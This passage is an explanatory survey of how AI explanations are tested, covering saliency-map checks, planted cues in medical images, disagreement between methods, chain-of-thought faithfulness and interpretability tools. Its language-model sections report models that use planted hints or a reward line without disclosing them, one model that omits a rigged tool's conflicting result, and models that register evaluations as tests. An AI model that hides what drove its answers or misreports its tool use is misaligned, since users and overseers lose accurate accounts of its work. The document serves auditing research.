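In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) reasoned that if a heat map depends on what a network has learned, destroying that learning should change the map. They replaced the weights of Inception v3, a classifier of everyday photographs, with random numbers in 17 steps, from the output back to the input. After each step they drew the heat maps again and compared them with the originals. They ran the same test on small networks that classify handwritten digits and pictures of clothing.

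They also trained the small networks on shuffled labels until the networks had memorised more than 95% of them. Such a network does no better than chance on new pictures. If its heat maps look like those of a network trained on the correct labels, the maps don't show how pictures relate to labels.

Plain gradients and GradCAM passed both tests. GradCAM makes a coarse heat map from the network's last convolutional layer, the last one that keeps the layout of the picture. Guided backpropagation failed. This variant of the gradient discards negative values on the way back through the network, and its maps barely changed even when every weight was random.

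Integrated gradients gave a mixed result. The outline of a bird was still visible after several blocks of the network had been randomized, and the order of the pixels by size of attribution stayed similar. But the signs of the attributions became random almost at once, which a viewer would miss on a map drawn without signs. The method roughly multiplies each pixel's gradient by the pixel's value. In a picture of a white digit on black, the black pixels have the value zero, so their attribution is zero whatever the weights are, and the digit's shape remains visible.

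Adebayo and colleagues also ran an edge detector, a standard filter that marks sharp transitions in a picture and uses no model. Its output closely resembled that of guided backpropagation. A doctor who sees the outline of a tumour highlighted may conclude that the network relied on the tumour, even though the edge detector would have drawn the same outline.

The failures may be weaker evidence than they first seemed. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) used pictures each containing two objects, such as a digit and a shape, and trained one network to name the digit and another to name the shape. The heat maps marked whichever object determined the label and looked different from those of a random network. Guided backpropagation passed this version of the test. It may have failed the original partly because a photograph of a single bird contains little else to highlight, whether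 or not the network is trained.

Whether an explanation passes also depends on how the tester measures similarity. *qZACH-ViT* (2026) describes a medical image classifier with a built-in heat map. Randomising all the weights produced a new map that had a cosine similarity of 0.963 with the old one, where 1 means the same pattern, so the map failed by that measure. It passed when judged by the most important tenth of the image patches, which overlapped by only 0.109, about what chance would give.

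For example, suppose a map has three patches, with values of 1.0, 1.1 and 0.9 before randomisation and 1.1, 0.9 and 1.0 after it. The cosine similarity is 0.99, because all the values are positive and nearly equal. But the patch that ranked first now ranks last, and the rank correlation is −0.5. A result is more convincing when several measures agree, as in *What Pixels Are Enough?* (2026), which tested a new saliency method on 100 photographs. The maps before and after randomisation had a correlation of 0.28, a cosine similarity of 0.36 and an overlap in area of 4%.

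Scrambling the weights has become a routine check. *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a systematic review of ways to evaluate explanations, lists several later versions, including one that averages over noisy copies of the input. *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) uses the check only to complement other evidence, because randomising from the output downwards has known shortcomings. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) calls the two original tests necessary but not sufficient. That seems right, because a program that coloured pixels by an arbitrary formula based on the weights would produce a new map whenever the weights changed, without explaining anything.

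Another common test starts with a blurred image and restores its pixels in order of attribution. If the attributions are faithful, the model's score should rise quickly. The results can conflict with those of the randomisation test. In *qZACH-ViT*, two methods did well on tests that altered the image, but their maps kept a cosine similarity near 1 after randomisation, so the paper treats their good scores with caution.

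### Planting a false cue

An engineer who has to approve a network that detects arthritis in knee X-rays may not know that it relies on a hospital's tag in the corner of the image. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) asked whether an explanation would alert her in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*.

They built such networks on purpose. In hand X-rays used to estimate bone age, they pasted the tag "MGH" onto the images of children before puberty, so that a network could recognise the class from the tag alone. They trained other networks with stripes or a blurred background as the cue, and did the same with knee X-rays and photographs of dogs. To confirm that a network relied on its cue, they added the cue to images from other classes and counted how often the prediction switched. They classed a network as faulty if its prediction switched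 more than 85% of the time, and as normal if it switched less than 10% of the time for every cue.

When a faulty network relies on a tag in a picture, the correct heat map marks only the tag. The table shows how closely each method's maps resembled that ideal, on a scale where 1 means identical and scores above 0.75 count as high. The first number in each cell is for the faulty network, and the second is for a normal network that ignored the tag.

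| Method | Hand X-rays | Knee X-rays | Dogs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.65 / 0.56 | 0.51 / 0.42 | 0.71 / 0.76 |
| SmoothGrad (gradients averaged over noisy copies) | 0.66 / 0.53 | 0.49 / 0.48 | 0.76 / 0.73 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.67 / 0.46 | 0.47 / 0.41 | 0.79 / 0.77 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.81 / 0.61 | 0.76 / 0.63 | 0.88 / 0.81 |

The second numbers should be far lower than the first but are not, so the first are less encouraging than they look. On the dog pictures, the gradient's map resembled the tag more closely when the network ignored the tag than when it used the tag. Guided backpropagation found the tag best but also produced the worst false alarms on all three datasets. Both results would be expected from a method close to an edge detector, since a printed tag has sharp edges. None of the methods reliably revealed the blurred background.

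So an engineer who sees the tag highlighted still doesn't know whether the network uses it. She would learn more by pasting the tag onto other X-rays, as the researchers did, and seeing whether the predictions change. This test needs only black-box access and no explanation, but she has to suspect the tag first.

An engineer who doesn't suspect a cue may only look at maps of ordinary, untagged pictures. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that the methods do not reveal an unknown cue in this situation, but their similarity figures don't settle the question. For every method except guided backpropagation, the maps from faulty and normal networks scored only 0.32 to 0.42 for similarity on untagged pictures, so the maps did differ. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) argues instead that some methods may be able to detect unknown cues. But an engineer usually doesn't have both a faulty and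 a normal network to compare, and a difference between their maps would not show her what caused it. When Adebayo and colleagues gave explanations to people who had not been warned about a cue, none of the methods led them to reject the faulty networks conclusively.

### Comparing heat maps with radiologists' outlines

*Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation* (Saporta, Gui and colleagues, 2022) compared heat maps from seven saliency methods with outlines that radiologists had drawn around signs of disease. A separate group of radiologists outlined the same images to show how well one expert matches another. One score was the area where the two regions overlap divided by the total area they cover. If a heat map and an outline each cover 100 pixels and share 50, the score is 50/150, or one third.

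GradCAM generally matched the outlines best, but all seven methods did significantly worse than the radiologists. The gap between GradCAM and the radiologists was largest for findings that were small or had complicated shapes, probably in part because GradCAM's grid is coarse.

A heat map may score low because it misrepresents the network, or because it correctly shows that the network relies on something other than the disease. Adebayo and colleagues mention a network for detecting hip fractures that relied on the type of scanner. No faithful map of that network could match a doctor's outline of the fracture. Yet an edge detector, which doesn't use the network at all, might score quite well on a lesion with a clear border. The comparison is therefore a weak test of faithfulness. It does help show whether a radiologist can use the heat map to find the disease, and those results were discouraging.

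Bigger models have not solved this. *Scaling Vision Models Does Not Consistently Improve Localisation-Based Explanation Quality* (2026) reports the finding in its title.

### When methods disagree about the same case

A practitioner who distrusts one method might try several and see whether they agree. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists who used explanations at work. Twenty-two of them almost always ran more than one method on the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree. One had seen two explanations of the same loan refusal, one in which a bankruptcy counted towards refusing the loan and one in which it counted towards granting it.

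Krishna and colleagues compared six explanation methods: LIME, the general-purpose version of SHAP, and four based on gradients. One of the models they used was a network trained on data about 4,937 defendants to predict whether their COMPAS score was high or low. For 10 of the 15 pairs of methods, the two rankings of the features were negatively correlated for several defendants, so features near the top of one list tended to be near the bottom of the other.

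Agreement on which features mattered most looked somewhat better, but that measure was lenient because the data had only seven features and the researchers compared the top five. Any two lists of five out of seven share at least three, so agreement could not fall below 60%, and random lists would reach 71% on average. Disagreement was stronger on the German credit data, which have twenty features, and stronger still for a network that sorts news articles by topic. For that network, most pairs of methods put fewer than a tenth of the top eleven words in the same position.

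For images, agreement between explanation methods depended on the size of the pieces they worked with. The rank correlation was 0.90 between LIME and SHAP, which both worked with whole patches, and 0.001 between integrated gradients and SmoothGrad, which worked with single pixels.

Some of this disagreement is harmless. Suppose a credit score is 0.01 times income in thousands of pounds plus 0.05 times years at an address, and the applicant earns £20,000 and has lived there for two years. The gradient ranks residence first, because one more year adds 0.05 and another £1,000 adds only 0.01. Multiplying each gradient by its input ranks income first, at 0.2 against 0.1. Both rankings are correct, because the gradient describes the effect of a small change, while gradient-times-input divides up the score. The gradient methods in the study fell into the same two groups. Plain gradients agreed with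 SmoothGrad, and gradient-times-input agreed with integrated gradients, but the two pairs disagreed with each other.

That doesn't help much if users don't know which question each method answers. When Krishna and colleagues showed practitioners pairs of conflicting explanations, in 86% of responses the practitioners either relied on an arbitrary rule, such as a favourite method, or said they had no way to decide. They chose SHAP in two thirds of the cases where it was an option. A lender could likewise pick the method that gives the reasons it prefers, and an applicant who receives one list of reasons wouldn't know there were others.

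*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training models so that explanation methods agree about them more often. This would make practitioners' work easier, but agreement is poor evidence of faithfulness. Gradient-times-input and integrated gradients, for example, agree largely because they compute nearly the same thing. Explanation methods also still disagree. In *qZACH-ViT*, several methods gave markedly different maps of one eye scan for the same prediction. Some maps marked a narrow strip near the bottom, and others spread over much of the image.

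### Building the explanation into the model

Rudin would avoid these problems by using interpretable models from the start. Two medical systems give some idea of what that costs in accuracy.

De Fauw, Ledsam and colleagues (2018), in *Clinically applicable deep learning for diagnosis and referral in retinal disease*, used two networks to read eye scans. The first turns a three-dimensional scan of the retina into a tissue map, which gives every point one of 15 labels for anatomy, disease or image faults. The second takes only this map as input and recommends one of four levels of urgency for referral. A clinician can compare the map with the scan to check whether the fluid or scar tissue it marks is there.

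The system made the wrong referral for 5.5% of 997 patients. The two best retina specialists had error rates of 6.7% and 6.8% using the same scans. To test whether the intermediate map reduced accuracy, the researchers trained an ordinary network to go straight from scan to referral. Its error rate was also 5.5%, so using the map did not reduce accuracy on this task.

When the researchers fed in scans from a different manufacturer's machine, the error rate jumped to 46.6%. The tissue maps showed layers of retina that did not exist, and the maps from the five copies of the first network differed greatly. A clinician could have seen from the maps that something was wrong, but not from a recommendation alone. The researchers retrained only the first network, adding 152 scans from the new machine, and errors fell to 4 in 116 patients, or 3.4%.

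Only half of this system can be inspected, though. The second network is an ordinary deep network, and there is no explanation of how it gets from the map to "urgent". De Fauw and colleagues also warn that a map with one label per point may leave out information that other diagnoses need.

The other system began as an attempt to understand Mirai, a deep network that uses a woman's mammograms to predict her risk of breast cancer over the next five years. In *AsymMirai*, Donnelly, Moffett and colleagues (2024), with Rudin as a co-senior author, noticed that Mirai gave low risk scores when they replaced one breast's image with a mirror image of the other, even when the images contained lesions that called for action. Mirai evidently relied on differences between the left and right breast.

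They built a simpler model, AsymMirai, on that idea alone. It keeps only Mirai's first stage, which extracts features from the images. In each of two views, it compares the features of the two breasts at each location and finds the window where they differ most, which is marked with a box on the mammogram. The risk score is the average of the two differences.

This model was somewhat less accurate than Mirai. The usual measure, the AUC, is the chance that a randomly chosen patient who develops cancer gets a higher score than one who doesn't, so guessing gives 0.5. For cancer within a year, AsymMirai scored 0.79 and Mirai 0.84. For cancer within five years, the figures were 0.66 and 0.71. The differences are statistically significant, though *AsymMirai* describes the performance as similar. At five years, the simpler model loses about a quarter of Mirai's advantage over guessing.

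In return, a radiologist can see some of the model's mistakes. In one false alarm, the box was in the wrong place because one view left out a breast implant. In another, the breast was badly positioned. Mirai was right about the first patient and wrong about the second. Because it produces only a score, nobody could have told from its output which prediction to distrust.

The paper also reports an AUC of 0.92 at three years for 183 patients in whom the box stayed in nearly the same place from one screening to the next. That figure warrants caution because only five of the 549 patients in the full stable-box group developed cancer.

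AsymMirai makes more sense as a replacement for Mirai than as an explanation of it. The two models' scores have a correlation of about 0.7, so one accounts for roughly half of the variation in the other. Donnelly and colleagues concede that they can't explain Mirai's score where the two models differ, which is Rudin's own objection to post-hoc explanations. Even when AsymMirai is used as a replacement, the box shows where the breasts differ but not what the first stage detected there. AsymMirai also inherits a racial gap in performance from that stage. Its three-year AUC was 0.73 for White patients and 0.63 for African American patients, and Mirai had a similar gap.

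Later work has built on the design. *Mammo-FM* (2025) rebuilds it on a newer image model and trains it partly to imitate Mirai's five-year scores. *VMRA-MaR* (2025) tracks whether the greatest difference stays in the same location across screenings and, if it does, gives that region more weight. This seems to conflict with the earlier data, in which patients with a stable location developed cancer less often than average (0.9% versus 2.6%).

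An explanation built into a model can still fail a test. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) describes an image classifier designed to show how much each patch contributes, and reports the results of running the randomisation test on it. Scrambling the weights changed the maps a good deal, though less by one measure of correlation than by another.

### Explanations in terms of named concepts

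Heat maps show where in an image a model detects something, but not what it detects. Concept-based methods try to name what it detects. In TCAV, one such method, the user collects example images of a concept, such as a clinical sign, and the software measures how much a class's score depends on that concept inside the network.

Adebayo and colleagues included TCAV in their tests with planted cues. It detected the tag and the stripes when they listed these as concepts, and it raised fewer false alarms than the heat maps. It was less reliable at detecting the blurred background, even when they tested for it. When the cue was not listed, the scores for the ordinary clinical concepts did not reveal it. A user of TCAV therefore has to think of the right concept in advance, which is the same difficulty the engineer had with the tag.

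One part of a concept bottleneck model scores a list of named concepts, and another part makes the assessment from those scores alone. If a chest X-ray model gives "enlarged heart" a score of 0.9 and predicts a high risk, a physician can check whether the heart is enlarged and correct the score if it is wrong.

The main objection is that the scores can contain information beyond the concepts they are named for. Suppose the model gives enlarged hearts a score of 0.91 in X-rays from one hospital and 0.93 in X-rays from another. The physician reads both as "enlarged heart", but the second part of the network can use the difference to identify the hospital. If one hospital has sicker patients, training will encourage this. The explanation then gives a medical reason for a prediction that depends partly on which hospital the patient went to.

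Rounding each concept score to yes or no removes any information hidden in the decimals. It may also reduce accuracy if the list of concepts was too short and the decimals were supplying the missing information. A network could still use rare patterns of yes/no scores as a code, since ten concepts can form 1,024 patterns. An auditor with white-box access can test for information hidden in the decimals by rounding the scores and measuring how much accuracy drops, although some of the drop may come from losing real uncertainty about the concepts.

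If the designers train the two parts together to get the final assessment right, training rewards the first part for encoding extra information in the scores. De Fauw and colleagues trained their first network only to match tissue maps that people had drawn, so its training did not reward this. Each point on its map also gets a single label, which leaves no decimals that could carry extra information. Their second network could still pick up accidental quirks in the maps. To rule that out, someone would have to alter the scan without changing the true tissue and check that the referral stays the same.

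## Tests of language models' explanations of their own judgments

A language model can write its own explanation, so nobody has to run LIME or read a heat map. A university that uses one to grade essays gets a few sentences about the argument and evidence with each grade, and an employer that uses one to rank applicants gets a paragraph on each. But the model writes the reasons the same way it writes the grade, and nothing in that process ensures that the reasons describe how it arrived at the grade.

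The model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, running all the text so far through its layers to pick a likely next one. Its training text includes many examples of people justifying judgments, and further training favours answers that people or automatic graders rate highly. The model therefore learns to write reasons that suit an essay graded B. Neither kind of training checks those reasons against the network's computation, so a model that graded an essay on its length could still write a sensible comment about its structure.

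A model's stated reasons can influence its grade only if the model writes them first. Reasoning models write a chain of thought before they answer, and each token becomes part of the input for the next, so the chain of thought can influence the grade. It may not be the only influence, because the network can also draw directly on the essay and the rest of the prompt.

### Planting a hint and reading the reasons

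Suppose an auditor submits an essay to a language model for grading, and it gets a C. She resubmits it with an added line saying that the head of department expects a B, and the grade becomes a B. If the model's explanation includes praise for the essay's evidence but no mention of the added line, it omits what changed the grade. The auditor needs only black-box access to run this test.

Researchers usually run the test on multiple-choice questions, where a changed answer is easy to spot. Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, traces the method to 2023 work by Turpin and colleagues, who added biasing features to prompts, such as a pattern in the position of the right answers or a suggestion from a supposed expert. The models followed these cues without mentioning them in their chains of thought.

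Anthropic's *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), by Chen and colleagues, made the test more systematic. They took questions from MMLU, a test of academic subjects, and GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, and added six kinds of hint. One was a user's opinion and another was the model's own supposed earlier answer. The others hid the answer in a visual pattern, in the question's metadata or in grading code, or presented it as improperly obtained information. They then looked only at the cases in which the hint had changed the answer:

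$$\text{disclosure rate}=\frac{\text{changed answers whose reasoning acknowledges the hint}}{\text{answers that the hint changed}}$$

Young reports that when models used a hint to answer a question, their chains of thought mentioned it 25% of the time for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek-R1. Chains of thought that left out the hint tended to be longer than those that mentioned it, so length does not indicate completeness. Reinforcement learning that rewarded only the final answer raised the rates modestly before the gains levelled off. When such training taught a model to exploit hints more often, its chain of thought mentioned the hints less than 2% of the time.

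These percentages can be too low, because a model's answers vary from run to run and some would have switched to the hinted option without the hint. Suppose 20 answers out of 100 switch, but the hint changed only 16 of them. If the chains of thought for five of those 16 acknowledge the hint, the measured rate is 25% (5 of 20), but the rate among answers the hint changed is 31% (5 of 16).

The rate also leaves out how often hints work. Here are two invented models, each with 100 hinted questions:

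| Model | Answers the hint changed | Hint acknowledged | Disclosure rate | Changed without acknowledgement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 2 | 20% | 8 |
| B | 60 | 45 | 75% | 15 |

Model B has a much better disclosure rate, but a person who relies on it will receive nearly twice as many answers with a hidden influence, so an auditor should ask for both the disclosure rate and the share of all answers that have a hidden influence.

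### Measurements on newer models

Young repeated the six-hint test on 12 open-weight reasoning models, whose weights anyone can download. Each model answered 498 questions once without a hint and once with each kind of hint, for a total of 41,832 runs. The hints changed 10,276 answers, about 29% of those given with a hint. Disclosure rates ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. A model's family and training predicted its rate better than its size did. So the low figures from 2025 don't apply to language models in general, and a buyer can't infer one model's rate from another's.

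Acknowledgment rates were lowest for the model's own supposed earlier answer (35.5%) and the user's opinion (53.9%). Young had expected them to be lowest for hints in metadata and grading code. Unfortunately, earlier answers and user opinions are the hints that ordinary assessments are most likely to contain. A teacher may mention the grade she has in mind, and a doctor who asks for a second opinion may include the first one.

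Whether a person learns of the hint's influence also depends on which text they read. A keyword search found acknowledgements of the hint in about 87.5% of the chains of thought and about 28.6% of the final answers. Young suggests that the models recognise the hint's influence and suppress it in what they show the user. The final answers may instead omit it because they are short summaries that leave out most things. In either case, an intermediary who forwards only the final answer will usually leave out the acknowledgement, even when the model wrote one.

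It can be hard to decide whether a model has acknowledged a hint. Its chain of thought might mention that the professor prefers C, say that this needs checking, and then argue for C on other grounds. Young applied three automatic classifiers to the same 10,276 cases and got overall acknowledgement rates that differed by up to 12.9 percentage points. For hints in the form of a user's opinion, agreement between classifiers fell as low as 0.06 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. A gap of a few points between two models is therefore little evidence of a real difference, though the gap between 40% and 90% is probably too large to come from the classifier.

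The choice of hint can matter even more. Young cites a study by Cornish and Rogers in which DeepSeek-R1 solved 445 logic puzzles and acknowledged harmful hints 94.6% of the time but helpful ones less than 2% of the time. An auditor who planted only harmful hints would greatly overestimate how often the model acknowledges hints.

An auditor can also test a model without a hint, by asking whether essay A is better than essay B and then, in a separate conversation, whether B is better than A. If the model answers yes to both and praises originality in one case and careful sourcing in the other, at least one set of reasons is suspect. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) describes contradictory yes/no questions as one way to detect unfaithful reasoning. It finds that models that write a long chain of thought are generally more faithful than others, but not entirely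 faithful.

### When a task needs the written reasoning

The hint experiments may make chains of thought look worse than they are. Using a hint that gives away the answer takes no work, so the model doesn't need to write about it. A harder task can take more steps than the network can perform in one pass through its layers, and then the model has to write intermediate results in the text, where a person can read them. In 2025 the evaluation organisation METR defended chains of thought in *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"*, a post by Von Arx, Deng and colleagues. Baker and colleagues distinguish the strict requirement that the text match the computation from a weaker one, that it reveal enough to warn a reader about unsafe behaviour.

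This defence works better for some assessments than for others. A model that checks whether a borrower can afford a loan may have to add up forty items of spending, and a reader can find any wrong total. But a model can mark an applicant down for a foreign surname without any calculation, so the influence that the applicant might most want to contest can easily leave no trace in the text.

Researchers can test whether a model's answer depends on its written reasoning by altering that reasoning. In 2023, Lanham and colleagues cut chains of thought short, paraphrased them and inserted mistakes into them, and found that the effect on the answer varied greatly between tasks. In the loan example, an auditor could change a monthly payment midway through the reasoning from £300 to £3,000. If the model still approves the loan, the calculation probably had little to do with the decision. If the model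 now refuses the loan, the calculation mattered, but something the text doesn't mention may have mattered too.

A designer can also make a model's answer depend on what it writes. Lyu and colleagues had a model translate a question into a program, which a computer ran to get the answer. Anyone can read the program to see how the answer was produced. This method suits questions such as whether a household qualifies for a benefit. Nobody can write such a program to judge the quality of an essay, and even in the benefit case a hint could influence the program the model writes.

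Newer models may depend less on written reasoning. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, writes that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. He adds that OpenAI has found GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. A task that required written reasoning in 2025 may no longer require it, which weakens the best argument for relying on the text.

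### Comparing the account with the computation

Researchers with white-box access can examine a network's activations, the numbers its layers produce as it processes a text. They try to find features, which are patterns in the activations that correspond to a recognisable concept, and then trace how these features affect one another and the output.

In 2025, Anthropic researchers traced how a Claude model adds 36 and 59. One group of features estimated the rough size of the sum, while another computed the last digit, 5, from the 6 and the 9. Together they gave 95. When the researchers asked the model how it had got the answer, it described the method that schools teach, which is to add the ones, carry the one and add the tens. The trace did not show the model using that method.

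The model's explanation of how it adds can be wrong without being deceptive. The model learned to explain addition from texts that explain it, and learned to add by whatever method reduced its errors in training, but training never connected the two. The same could be true of a model that was trained on thousands of teachers' comments and separately learned to predict grades.

A model's account can mislead by omission. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, gave Claude Opus 4.6 a sum whose answer is 491 and told it to use a calculation tool that they had rigged to return 492. Although its instructions were to report results accurately, the model reported 491 without mentioning the conflict, so a reader would assume that the tool had confirmed the answer. A trace of the model's internal features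 showed that those for "ends in 91" were already active while it read the question, and that they outweighed the feature for the tool's "ends in 92".

### What individual neurons contribute

Tracing is easier if the parts of a network have meanings that people can state. For years researchers thought that single neurons mostly lacked such meanings. One neuron in an image model, for example, responded to both cats' faces and the fronts of cars. The usual theory, called superposition, was that a network with too few neurons for its concepts stores unrelated concepts in the same neurons. Researchers therefore trained a second model to separate the mixed concepts into features. *God Help Us, Let's Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques* reports that different teams that mapped the same network this way got different results, and that a feature that seemed to mean "God" could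 respond to text with no logical connection to religion.

In October 2026, Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that the field had misread its main examples. He thinks a neuron starts by detecting one idea and then expands to related ones. For example, one neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and eventually "do it yourself" as well. Similarly, according to Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all*, Cammarata now thinks the cat-and-car neuron detects pointy things, since it also responds to pool tables but not to a dobermann's face.

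Cammarata estimates that in Qwen3-32B, an open-weight language model, roughly 90% of neurons have one main job, counting a neuron's positive and negative activations separately. About 7% have two related jobs, and he does not yet understand 2–4%. He calls this a working hypothesis and warns that the figures depend on how many weak activations one includes and what one considers a single job.

In 2023, a project that Cammarata had started at OpenAI could interpret only about 1.7% of the neurons in GPT-2 XL. Zvi Mowshowitz points out in *I Can See Everything* that the rise from 1.7% to 90% is not a like-for-like comparison. A fairer comparison uses GPT-2 XL again. Hindustan Times reports that Cammarata now finds one main meaning for about 70% of a random sample of 500 of its neurons. That is still a large change, and much of it comes from better tools.

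*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), a study from Anthropic's fellowship programme, reached a similar conclusion with a different method. It examined what a neuron adds to the model's output as well as what activates it. One neuron is active for two unrelated subjects, a password-cracking program called John the Ripper and the author of the fourth Gospel, but in both cases it makes the model more likely to output the word "John". Neurons contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the sampled cases.

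Being able to interpret individual neurons is not yet enough to interpret a model's assessment. Shone and Dunlap found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, though most of them represent related concepts. The number of neurons involved also grows with the size of the model. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, the technical companion to Cammarata's essay, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) found that few neurons matter for any one token. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) tested this on 23 open models by switching off the weakest neurons until predictions worsened by a fixed amount. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons that had to stay on fell from 37.9% to 21.5% as the models grew, but the largest model still needed about twenty times as many neurons per token as the smallest.

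According to Hindustan Times, Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind doubts that anyone can guarantee a complete picture of a model's workings, because a neuron with a harmless meaning can have a harmful effect in combination with another. In a hiring model, a neuron for a district and a neuron for a type of first name might together stand in for ethnicity, although neither represents it alone, so an auditor who found no neuron for ethnicity could not conclude that ethnicity had no effect on how the model ranked applicants.

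Neurons already have some practical use. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), Shone and Dunlap used selected neurons to detect harmful text. The neurons generally did better than a keyword search, but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

### Translating internal activity into text

Other tools turn activations directly into words, without interpreting individual neurons. The Jacobian lens, refined by Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) in *Circuits Updates*, uses just one linear calculation per layer to read out the concepts that a model represents there. The natural language autoencoder of Fraser-Taliente and colleagues turns activations into whole paragraphs.

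It consists of two copies of the language model under study. The verbaliser receives the activation at one token, a long list of numbers, and writes a description of it. The reconstructor receives only the description and tries to recover the numbers. Training rewards the pair when the recovered activation is close to the original. The researchers measure success as the fraction of variance explained:

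$$\text{FVE}=1-\frac{\mathbb E\,\lVert h-\hat h\rVert^2}{\mathbb E\,\lVert h-\bar h\rVert^2}$$

Here *h* is the original activation, *ĥ* is the reconstruction and *h̄* is the average activation. A reconstructor that ignored the text and always guessed the average would score 0, and a perfect one would score 1. The researchers first trained both copies on summaries of ordinary text, which gave a score of about 0.3 to 0.4. Further training raised it to between 0.6 and 0.8. So the descriptions miss 20% to 40% of the variation, and the missing part could include whatever determined a particular assessment.

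The verbaliser produces such a description from only one activation, taken from the moment of the judgment. By contrast, if an employer asks a model afterwards why it ranked an applicant third, the model can reread the whole conversation and work out a reason that played no part in the ranking. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues speculate that having only the activation leaves the verbaliser less room to invent a rationale.

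### Checking the translation

A good reconstruction score does not prove that a description is true, because the two copies could develop a private code in which word choice carries information that no human reader would notice. To test for this, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues paraphrased the descriptions, shuffled their bullet points and translated them into French. These changes would disrupt a code that depended on exact wording, but the reconstruction score dropped only slightly, so the information seems to be mostly in the ordinary meaning of the text.

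The researchers also checked the descriptions against facts they already knew. On five such tests, the descriptions became more informative during training, though sometimes only slightly. For Claude Opus 4.6, the score on a classification test rose from 83% to 86%.

A stronger check is to edit a description and see whether the model's behaviour changes to match. In one test, Claude Opus 4.6 was completing a rhyme about a man who grabbed a carrot. The description of its activations at the end of the first line suggested that it planned to finish with "rabbit". The researchers changed the rabbit to a mouse in the description and changed the other rhyming words to match. They ran both versions through the reconstructor and added the difference between the results to the model's activations. The model stopped ending the rhyme with "rabbit", and its most common endings became "mouse" and "house",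 though the edit succeeded only about half the time.

In the rhyme test, inserting the word "mouse" might simply make the model more likely to write "mouse". Another experiment avoids this problem. A user asked for a random odd number, while the instructions contained a line of code that rewarded even ones. The model almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward, so it would have failed a hint test. The descriptions did mention the reward. When the researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the descriptions and applied the difference as before, odd answers became more common, although the edit did not specify a number.

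Individual claims are much less reliable. Some descriptions quoted phrases that were not in the text. For a passage about Korean historical records, one named a chronicle that the passage did not mention. Claims about the general theme were right more often than claims about details, and claims that recurred at several nearby tokens were more likely to be true. Deleting a true claim tended to make the reconstruction worse than deleting a false one did, but the effect was too noisy to determine whether any single claim was true.

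Those error rates concern claims about the input text, which anyone can check. Claims about the model's reasoning can't be checked against a record, so the researchers tested whether these claims change in the expected direction. They looked for descriptions that treated a situation as a test when the model had not written this itself. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports such descriptions in 16% of runs of a test of destructive coding and on 26% of problems in a popular coding benchmark, compared with less than 1% of real conversations. Making the test prompts more realistic tended to make these descriptions less common.

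These percentages do not measure how strongly the model represents a situation as a test. In one test where the model could blackmail an engineer, the descriptions showed less awareness of being tested than the model's own writing did. The researchers sampled only 50 tokens from responses thousands of tokens long, and probably missed the relevant passage. Running the verbaliser on every token would take a lot of computation, because it writes hundreds of tokens about each one.

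In December 2026, Lindsey wrote that Anthropic runs production monitors based on tools that translate activity into text, but that these tools are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. A monitor that makes some false claims can still be useful if a person follows up on what it flags, but a primary defence would also have to catch the cases that the descriptions miss. An auditor can likewise follow up on a description of a single assessment. If it mentions an applicant's surname, that does not prove the surname affected the ranking, but the auditor can change the surname and see whether the ranking changes.

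## Experiments on people who receive explanations

A faithful explanation may still not help the person who reads it. Researchers test whether it does by giving people cases to judge and comparing their decisions with and without explanations.

In the usual design, people judge some cases alone, some with a model's assessment, and some with the assessment and an explanation of it. The researchers know the right answers and include some wrong assessments. They measure accuracy (the share of decisions that are right), over-reliance (here, the share of wrong assessments that people accept) and under-reliance (the share of correct assessments that people reject). If people with a model do better than both people alone and the model alone, researchers call this complementary performance.

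Accuracy can be misleading on its own. Here is an invented experiment with 100 yes/no cases, in which the model is right about 80:

| | Assessment only | Assessment and explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Correct assessments accepted | 64 of 80 | 76 of 80 |
| Wrong assessments accepted | 8 of 20 | 16 of 20 |
| Right decisions | 76 of 100 | 80 of 100 |

The explanations raised people's accuracy by four percentage points, but people also accepted twice as many wrong assessments, and they could have reached 80% accuracy by accepting every assessment. If half of the assessments had been wrong, and people had still accepted the same percentage of the correct ones and the same percentage of the wrong ones, their accuracy would have been 70% without explanations and about 58% with them. The outcome of an experiment therefore depends partly on the proportion of wrong assessments the researchers include.

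Over-reliance is also a harsh measure of a single decision because it depends on the outcome. Fok and Weld (2023), in *In Search of Verifiability*, imagine two loan applicants with identical files, one of whom repays while the other defaults. A lender who follows the same advice for both has relied on it correctly once and over-relied once, though she had no way to tell the applicants apart. Fok and Weld would instead judge her by whether she accepts advice when the model is more likely than she is to be right. Most experiments count outcomes, which is reasonable over many cases.

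### Clinicians with sound and biased models

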